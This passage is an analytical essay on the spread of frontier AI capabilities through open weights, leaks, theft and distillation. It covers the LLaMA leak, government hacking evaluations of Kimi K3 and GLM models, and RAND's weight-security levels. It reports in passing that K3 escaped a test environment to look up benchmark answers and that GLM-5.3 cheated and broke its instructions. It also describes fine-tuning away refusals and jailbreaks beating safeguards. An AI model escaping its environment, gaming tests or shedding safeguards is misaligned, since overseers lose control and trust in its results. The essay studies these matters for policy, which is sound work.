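# The proliferation problem: how frontier AI capabilities spread through open release, theft and copying

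## The argument of 2023 and the LLaMA leak

The proliferation problem is the difficulty of keeping an AI model's capabilities under its developer's control. Other people may download the model, steal it or build one as good, and the developer's rules for its own users then don't bind them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the problem its name. The white paper had 24 authors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called it the main existing paper proposing regulation of frontier AI.

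"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, defined a frontier model as a highly capable general model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, for instance by letting a non-expert design and make a biological weapon. It did not consider any model in use in mid-2023 to have reached that point, but held that it was prudent to assume the next generation might. It argued that such models are hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and capabilities spread.

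### Weights, training and use

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to calculate how a text is likely to continue. Training sets the weights. A computer runs the model on existing text, compares its guess at the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual next token, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Using the finished model, called inference, does not change its weights. The program runs through them once for each token of the answer. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of new data. It can teach a general model a specialist's vocabulary, and it can also erode the model's refusals of dangerous requests.

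A model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and lets others send questions to its service. With an open-weight model (Anderljung and colleagues say "open-source"), anyone can download the file, run it and modify it, whatever the licence says. Developers train refusals into the weights, but they run filters, monitoring and bans on their own servers. Someone with a private copy can therefore fine-tune the refusals away, and the safeguards on the developer's servers don't apply to that copy.

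### Expensive to build, cheap to run

Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, while running a finished one cost vastly less. Far more people can therefore afford to misuse a frontier model than to build one. While only the developer has the weights, would-be misusers have to go through a service that can block them. Once they can get the weights themselves, they can avoid both the service and the cost of training, and they can pass copies on.

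A rule of thumb from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) shows how wide the gap is. Producing one token takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter. Training takes about 6 per parameter for each token of training text: 2 to make the guess and another 4 to work out the corrections. Researchers still count this way, for example in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). Take 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the dimensions of the middle model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024):

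- Training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- One answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × 70 billion × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations.
- Training therefore costs as much computing as about 45 billion answers.

For the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same figure Meta published.

The number of parameters cancels out when the compute used to train a model is compared with the compute used to run it, so the ratio depends only on the amount of training text and the length of the answers. Longer tasks narrow the gap, but training still takes as much compute as 45 million tasks of a million tokens each. A company with a huge number of users may well use more compute running its model than it used training it, but a criminal with one copy doesn't have those users to serve.

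Anderljung and colleagues noted that people can seldom run frontier models on consumer machines and tend to need rented chips in a data centre. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025), a survey, reports that a technique called QLoRA can fine-tune a model of 65 billion parameters on a single 48-gigabyte chip in about 24 hours. QLoRA compresses the model's weights and trains only a small add-on.

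### Three ways out, and five examples

A developer may publish the weights, after which any internet user can copy them. A rival may reproduce the result, which according to Anderljung and colleagues commonly happened within one to two years, since many of the most capable models relied on simple methods and freely available data. Or someone may steal the weights, possibly before the developer has released anything. The authors gave five examples of capabilities that spread:

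| Original | What followed | Time | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (Nvidia; images of faces) | The same model | Immediate | Nvidia released it openly in February 2019; fake social media accounts with its faces turned up later that year |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind; protein structures) | OpenFold | About 2 years | An outside group rebuilt and released a similarly capable model |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI; text) | Gopher | About 7 months | DeepMind built a model that did better on many tests |
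| LLaMA (Meta; text) | The same model | About 1 week | Users posted the weights against Meta's terms |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI; text) | Alpaca | About 3 months | Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA on an OpenAI model's outputs for under $600 |

The paper warned that these cases are not necessarily typical and that some may be harmless or beneficial. The examples are arguably weaker than that caveat suggests. StyleGAN and AlphaFold 2 are narrow models, which the paper's own definition of frontier AI excludes. Gopher shows GPT-3's level of ability reaching another rich laboratory, not criminals. The seven-month gap between the two models ends when DeepMind appears to have developed Gopher, but the public did not hear of it until 19 months after GPT-3. A footnote concedes that Alpaca did not match the model it imitated, and how well such copying works is disputed. Of the five cases, only LLaMA involved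 a general language model spreading against its developer's terms.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the models carried a noncommercial licence, and Meta would grant access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". The paper *LLaMA* (2023) reported that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 at less than a tenth of the size and could run on a single graphics chip, a passage that Willison quoted in *Introducing LLaMA*.

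On Friday 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and it spread quickly, as CyberScoop reported in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. People shared the files over BitTorrent, which has no central server to shut down because everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described it as the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak, and a spokesperson conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy.

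Meta then sent a copyright notice on 20 March asking GitHub, a code-sharing site, to remove a repository named llama-dl (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the request to the whole network of copies that users had made of the repository, 403 repositories in all. This removed repositories that directed people to the weights, but not the copies of the weights on people's own disks, which Meta had no other means of recalling.

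The leak doesn't fit neatly into the three routes of open release, theft and copying. Meta had not published the weights, and nobody is known to have broken into its systems. It had given copies to many approved recipients, any of whom could pass them on. Its control over access, which was nearly the only safeguard, lasted a week. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who went looking. In a 2023 letter to Mark Zuckerberg, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked whether Meta had considered other arrangements, such as letting researchers use the model through its own servers. They also complained that the model had few built-in protections. ChatGPT would refuse to write a note in which someone posed as the reader's son and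 begged for money, but LLaMA would write it.

The leak provides little evidence of harm. In their June letter, the senators cited automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and Alpaca, which Stanford had already taken offline; the rest of the letter concerned what spammers and criminals might do. Developers took to the model (Fortune, 2024). *GPT4All* (2023) fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA in about eight hours for about $100 and released a free compressed version for ordinary computers. Meta said after the leak that it would not give up open research (Fortune, 2023), and in July it released the successor, Llama 2, openly and for commercial use. The leak is good evidence that weights spread quickly and permanently, but whether a leak is disastrous depends on what the model can do, and LLaMA could do little that was dangerous.

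### Finding the danger after the copies are out

That last point is hard to rely on, because nobody can test a general model for everything. Users found that telling a language model to reason step by step made it markedly better at solving problems. Years after GPT-3's release, one user discovered a nonsense word that made it malfunction. Fine-tuning and new tools, such as search engines or calculators, can also raise a model's abilities without its developer's help. Anderljung and colleagues concluded in a footnote that people may learn how important it was to contain a model only after someone has released, reproduced or stolen it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had made a similar point about LLaMA in his newsletter, comparing each further model in circulation to a roll of the dice.

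When a model spreads, its developer also loses the usual response to misuse, which is to tighten the model or its filters as users find wordings that get round the safeguards. The paper recommended that developers repeat a light risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and be able to withdraw a model at short notice. All of this depends on the developer still controlling every copy. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous skill, its developer can work on a fix. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix the copies others already hold, and news of the skill reaches misusers along with everyone else.

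### What the authors grant, and what they propose

They still did not oppose open release in general. It makes advanced AI cheaper to obtain and lets academics study larger models, which helps the public hold developers to account. They called it potentially "an important public good". They also held that a capability counts as dangerous only if access to it significantly increases the risk of harm over what people could already do without the model, which rules out repeating instructions found in any library.

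For frontier models, they suggested that developers should perhaps not openly release potentially dangerous capabilities until safe deployment is "demonstrably feasible", just as security researchers keep a software flaw quiet until the maker has had time to issue a patch. Under their graded scheme, frontier rules should add no restrictions if assessors judge severe risks extremely unlikely. If assessors find no severe risks but remain notably uncertain, the developer might limit the transfer of weights to high-risk parties and watch for new evidence for a period such as 12 months. A model with some severely dangerous uses and some safe ones calls for strict safeguards, including limits on fine-tuning. If the developer cannot confidently control a severe risk, it should not deploy the model, should guard it against theft and should consider deleting it.

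The comparison with software flaws is limited. Secrecy about a software flaw ends with a patch, usually fairly soon. It is much less clear what would serve as the patch for a model that could help someone design a pathogen, and the white paper does not specify what would count as a demonstration of safety. Some of its co-authors also worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, whose newest models were closed. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a short summary of the white paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager call suspicion about such ties "healthy". Opponents of restrictions also raise substantive objections.

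### When others can simply rebuild it

Capabilities would spread even if every developer kept its weights secret and no one stole them, because rebuilding a given model keeps getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes the falling cost to hardware that performs more operations per dollar and algorithms that need fewer operations to reach the same performance. Chips used for machine learning doubled the computing available per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months. Together, these trends would make the task about 160 times cheaper over four years. Its recorded cost fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of at least 200, so the two trends account for most of the drop.

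Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training, a distinction they took from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) by Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, so those with the largest budgets move ahead as well. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a big investor that is the first to train a model with some new capability. A mid-sized company gets there later and an individual later still, by which time the big investor's models can do much more.

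The access effect is a problem for the plan to regulate a handful of developers. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their plan partly relies on training staying expensive, and that if millions of people could build such models, governments might do better to regulate their use and prepare defences. In that case, keeping weights secret could only delay the spread of these capabilities.

The performance effect makes the delay useful. If the largest investors generally reach dangerous capabilities first, a regulator who watches those few companies will usually learn of a danger before most people can reproduce it. The leaders can also use their better models for defence, for example by finding software flaws and having them repaired before others find the same flaws with weaker models.

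But being ahead does not in itself protect anyone. A model that can help make a pathogen remains just as dangerous when the leader builds a better one, unless the better model can help stop the pathogen. Pilz and colleagues doubt that it always could, because even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one helped to design. The lead can also shrink when a task has a ceiling, because the leaders can't improve beyond it and everyone else catches up. In reading handwritten digits, for example, programs passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, which left little room for improvement.

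The 2023 argument is therefore strongest as an argument about time. Its force depends on how long a leading model's capabilities take to reach individuals (Moonshot's Kimi K3 models allow a recent measurement) and on whether anyone uses that time to build defences. Publishing the model's weights eliminates this delay. An individual who would have waited years for training costs to fall can have the capability on the day of release, and needs only the hardware to run it.

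## Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro: what an open release makes available

Hardware is a serious obstacle to running Kimi K3. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched the model on its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, forty times as many as the model in the worked example above. At 16 bits per parameter, they take up 5.6 terabytes. Compression to 4 bits reduces this to 1.4 terabytes, which still fills about 18 accelerators (the specialised chips in AI data centres) with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The model needs further memory for the text it is processing. The actual download is slightly larger than 1.4 terabytes, at 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026).

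K3 needs less arithmetic than its size suggests. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters to calculate each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights, gives the number as about 104 billion. At 2 operations per parameter, a token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, instead of the 5.6 × 10¹² it would take if all the parameters were used. But the next token may use different parameters, so all 2.8 trillion have to be held in memory.

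A university, a company or a well-funded criminal group can therefore run a private copy, but a person with only a gaming computer can't. Hosting firms load the weights onto their own machines and rent access to people who can't run the model themselves. A host can monitor and ban customers, much as the developer of a closed model can. But each host sets its own rules, and a customer who dislikes them can try another host or rent chips and run the model directly.

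Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* lists two things a user needs besides the weights of a very capable model: the computing power to run it and a harness, the software that gives the model tools it knows how to use. This is a fair objection to the worry that a lone amateur could misuse the weights, but it has less force against a group with funds, which can rent chips and use a ready-made harness. Moonshot ran many of its own tests inside Claude Code, a harness made by its American competitor Anthropic, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

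Those tests were for K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot launched it in late October and put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. It is K3 with much more reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. How far an open-weight model trails the leading models depends a good deal on the test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives K3.1 Pro 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Agent Arena, a ranking based on how real users' sessions turn out, it came first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

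### Measuring the lag

Capability lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs equally well on a given test. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures this lag for hacking. AISI gave open-weight and closed models the same tests, looked for the leading closed model that each open-weight model matched, and counted the months between the two releases.

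One set of tests had 70 narrow tasks, each on a particular skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). Eighteen suit a technical person with little security training, 8 call for an expert with at least ten years' experience, and the other 44 lie in between. Each model had five attempts at each task.

AISI also built a "cyber range", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to carry out a 32-step attack without help. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI compared the average number of steps completed.

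| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, June 2026) | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| V4-Pro | 32-step attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

AISI's headline figure for the lag is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro, in the last row of the table, must have lagged by more than seven months on this test, because it got less far through the network than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading models for hacking even when it came out. The headline figure describes GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested, better than it describes open-weight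 models in general.

AISI treats the network results as the weaker evidence because it has only a few such ranges. When a model stops partway, the step count doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or failed to keep track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The figures cover only hacking. For general ability, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier estimated the lag at four to eight months, using other organisations' data.

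The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run through the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. AISI used other hosts for the open-weight models, so its actual costs may have differed. For someone who can tolerate frequent failures, V4-Pro's price may matter more than its lag, since one Opus run costs as much as about 70 V4-Pro runs.

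### A short lag and a wide gap

Four days before Moonshot published K3's weights, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found in a joint test that the model was "significantly below" the most recent leading models at hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each model is told about a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program to making it run the attacker's own code, which amounts to taking over the target. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 per cent and GLM-5.2 24.4, while the leading US models averaged 76.2. K3 never reached the last stage, which the US models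 reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network, K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best US models to step 28.5.

These results are compatible with a lag of a few months, because the same lag produces a larger score gap when the leading models improve faster. If the best closed models score 30 per cent in February and 75 per cent in April, an open-weight model that scores 30 per cent in July is 45 points behind them, although it matches their score from five months earlier.

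Something like this seems to have happened in the spring of 2026. AISI counted two closed models that appeared in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. Its lag study matched GLM-5.2 with models from before the jump, whereas the joint assessment set K3 against the most capable US models of July. (The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers another possible reason for the gap, that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of US models.)

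Averages also obscure a model's best runs. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, while the most capable closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. If K3's true success rate were 10 per cent and each run were independent, an attacker would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts and an 88 per cent chance in twenty. One success in ten runs is weak evidence for that rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 40. The simulated network also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a failed attempt doesn't hinder the next one. In a well-guarded network, the first failure might end the attack. The two institutes concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had given it access and told it to.

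Some benchmark scores overstate the model's ability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that K3 escaped a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular had similar trouble with GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, which succeeded at multistage attacks but broke its instructions in separate tests.

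### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

If open-weight models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months, one should have equalled Claude Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI had warned against that inference because its figures didn't show whether open-weight developers could repeat the April jump. The date matters because Anthropic had used the time before open-weight models caught up for defence. It gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

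By late September, Anthropic thought this head start was over. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. A trade press headline was a little more cautious, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about GLM-5.3 because it sells closed models that compete with it, but CAISI had also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

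A combined index of hacking tests suggests a longer wait. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that the research group Epoch AI found GLM-5.3 scored level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. GLM-5.3 was out by 17 September, when CAISI published its assessment. If Epoch counted back from the release, those closed models date from mid-March at the latest, before Mythos Preview.

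AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of its expert-level tasks, and that a later version completed the 32-step attack in six of ten runs and a second, previously unsolved range in three of ten. K3's single complete run is well short of that. GLM-5.3 has come close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but none of these results shows an open-weight model matching it overall. K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash are newer and may match it, but neither government institute appears to have published a test of them.

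### Which safeguards survive release

Moonshot's filters, monitoring and bans don't reach private copies of K3, and AISI notes that anyone who has a model's weights can often reverse its trained refusals easily. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), an OpenAI study, provides some evidence about how capable a model remains afterwards. OpenAI's researchers retrained the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as dangerous as they could make it, and found that they could remove its refusals without making it less capable. A developer who wants to know what a release will make available has to test a model altered in this way, because the original's refusals don't show what others will be able to do with a copy.

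The altered gpt-oss scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and at most slightly above existing open-weight models on biology tests. These comparisons were an estimate of marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools and information allow. A dangerous model may add little marginal risk if an equally dangerous one is already free to download.

Attackers may not need to remove a model's safeguards. K3's didn't stop it from attempting the attacks the two institutes requested. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but not persistently enough to hinder the testing. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it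 didn’t*. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models.

This changes what the score gap means. The institutes switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, and an ordinary customer can't do that. A would-be attacker may find a model that scores 32 per cent and complies more useful than one that could score 76 per cent but refuses. Closed models' safeguards can also be bypassed. The Next Web also reported that the nonprofit Far.ai had found hundreds of ways around those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the developers can fix these weaknesses.

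Keeping such models closed would also deprive defenders of models they can run on their own machines, without sending data to anyone, and that the provider can't change or withdraw. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

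### Leaving hacking out of the training data

A developer who can't control a model after release can try to limit what it learns beforehand. Refusal training teaches the model not to use a skill but leaves the skill in the weights. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the skill from forming, so a later user has less to uncover. "Deep Ignorance" tested this approach in 2025, and Moonshot applied it to K3.1 Pro.

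According to Maier's account of the release post, Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the reinforcement-learning tasks. For the open release, it removed both from training but kept the ordinary programming. It then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts, using recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code of its choosing.

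AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that the unfiltered version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released one 81.0 per cent. Constantin added that K3 had solved 33.3 per cent and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 85.7. The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the new training had raised the score 57.2 points above K3's, and the filter removed only about a sixth of that gain. Moonshot has not published the test, and the results are weak evidence of how the models would do on ExploitBench, which uses different flaws and gives credit for partial success.

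The small effect is not very surprising. Moonshot wanted to keep K3.1 Pro's coding ability, and someone who understands how programs work already knows much of what it takes to break them. The filter also seems to have covered only the training that Moonshot added to K3, so whatever K3 had already learned about hacking would have carried over. K3's weights had been public since July in any case.

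Moonshot said it aimed to avoid open releases that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under this rule, open-weight models can become more dangerous whenever closed ones do, as long as they stay a little behind. The rule also treats a closed model with filters and bans as equivalent to a file that anyone can run without them. V4.1-Flash is a better comparison for marginal risk because it was also open, and it scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test. On that evidence, the release added less to what attackers could already download than its 81 per cent suggests.

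Moonshot compared the two versions as they were at the end of training, and it is unclear how easily someone else could restore the missing 9.5 points. If a little fine-tuning is enough, the filter protects little better than a trained refusal. If restoring them takes training on the scale Moonshot used, few people could afford it, and those who could might prefer to start from V4.1-Flash.

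## Theft of weights and copying through paid access

Moonshot chose to publish K3.1 Pro's weights. Developers of closed models keep theirs private, but outsiders can still acquire capabilities from them, either by stealing the weights or by distillation, which means training another model on the closed model's answers. A thief gets the model itself, including skills that its developer blocks or hasn't noticed. Distillation produces only an imitation, built on the distiller's own model and limited to what the closed model's service lets through. Guarding the weights does little to prevent distillation, because distillers can collect the answers as paying customers.

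### What it takes to guard the weights

How hard it is to steal model weights depends on who attempts it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, sorts attackers into five classes and sets a security level for each. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and compiled 38 ways of getting at weights, from exploiting flaws in outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. A developer at Security Level 3 (SL3) can probably stop attackers in the lowest three classes.

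| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Ordinary good practice, such as software updates, a second login step and access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, and only through software that hinders copying; approval by several people for sensitive steps |
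| SL4 | The standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware that caps how fast data can leave, chips that protect the weights even while in use |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, suppliers that are in-house or extremely reliable, protection equal to that of top-secret material |

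Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the others. SL1 and SL2 are mostly what any careful company does, and they leave out insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2. From SL3 upwards, the developer has to assume that the attacker has some unexpected advantage, such as a job at the company or knowledge of a software flaw that nobody else has found.

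The size of the weights helps the defender because large files take longer to steal. If hardware limits the outgoing connection to one megabyte per second, copying out a closed model as large as K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would take 18 days. The same connection could carry about 250 answers of 1,000 tokens every second, because text takes up little space. A popular service may need many times that capacity, though, and raising the cap would also speed up a theft. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them very useful and nearly harmless to legitimate use, while others considered them ineffective and costly.

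RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. A commercial model has to answer customers over the internet, and RAND did not believe that products already on the market could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Protecting one would require new hardware that can answer queries but can't release the weights. SL5 also slows ordinary work, since engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault. RAND expected that some measures would take years, partly because they require data centres to be built differently, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies. In 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues) set out a first version of a standard for the level, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* called for a national effort to reach it.

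The levels are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### What developers promise, and against whom

Anthropic's current security commitment does not cover attacks by the most capable states. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, a set of misuse filters and security controls. Anthropic introduced these protections with Claude Opus 4, as its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes. The security controls are meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and states that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not states that target Anthropic specifically.

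The policy also excludes the insiders best placed to take the weights from the attackers it aims to stop. Anthropic (2026) notes in its record of changes to the policy that in May 2025 it excluded "sophisticated insiders" as well as those working for a state. "Sophisticated" here refers to access rather than skill, and covers anyone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic still planned controls for them, including approval by a colleague before anyone gets access and fake weights as bait for intruders, but it doesn't claim that these controls would stop them.

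Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security roughly in line with SL4 for a model that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. It recommends this to the whole industry but says it can't commit to following it alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a stronger argument against pausing alone than against tightening security alone, because a rival's poor security makes Anthropic's weights less useful to a thief only if the rival's model is about as capable. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, points out that the policy has no separate threshold for hacking, although hacking was the reason for keeping Mythos Preview from the public.

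Google DeepMind has based its security targets on RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended SL2 for models that reach its thresholds for biological weapons or hacking, SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate it. By RAND's definitions, SL2 does not cover attacks by crime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 listed kinds of controls, such as layered defences and restricted access, but did not link them to RAND's levels, so it is harder to tell which attackers OpenAI expected to stop.

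California law adds little to these promises. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum level of security. Developers do not have to report every theft to the state, because unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

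The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and its code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, gives the details. Signatories name the attackers they intend to stop, who must include insiders and outside attackers not working for a state. They also adopt the code's list of controls or equivalents, and report a theft of weights within five days, even if it has hurt no one. But the code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. An open release by one company can therefore end another company's duty under the code to guard its weights, and the exemption will cover more closed models as open-weight ones improve.

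### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

As of December 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone broke in and stole the weights of a closed frontier model. The closest cases are LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, both of which leaked from copies that their developers had handed out. Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that a customer's employee had leaked the company's model.

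This is weak evidence that no theft has happened. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, and such intruders usually go unnoticed for years. A company that did notice might prefer not to disclose the theft, and SB 53 often wouldn't require it to.

Linwei Ding's theft of AI trade secrets from Google often comes up in this connection, though it did not involve weights. US prosecutors indicted the former engineer in 2024 for stealing the secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026), and a jury convicted him in January 2026. His files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres. Such knowledge is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's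 memories, and some of it can be passed on in a short conversation, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. But it is less useful to a criminal, who would still have to train a model.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the other case, in which a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's service and used models outside their assigned work. They had access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block biological requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and was able to contain it within 90 minutes because the contractors had only a key, not the weights.

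### From Alpaca to reasoning traces

Distillation works through ordinary access to a model, without a break-in. The distiller sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and fine-tunes another model, the "student", to predict each next token in those answers.

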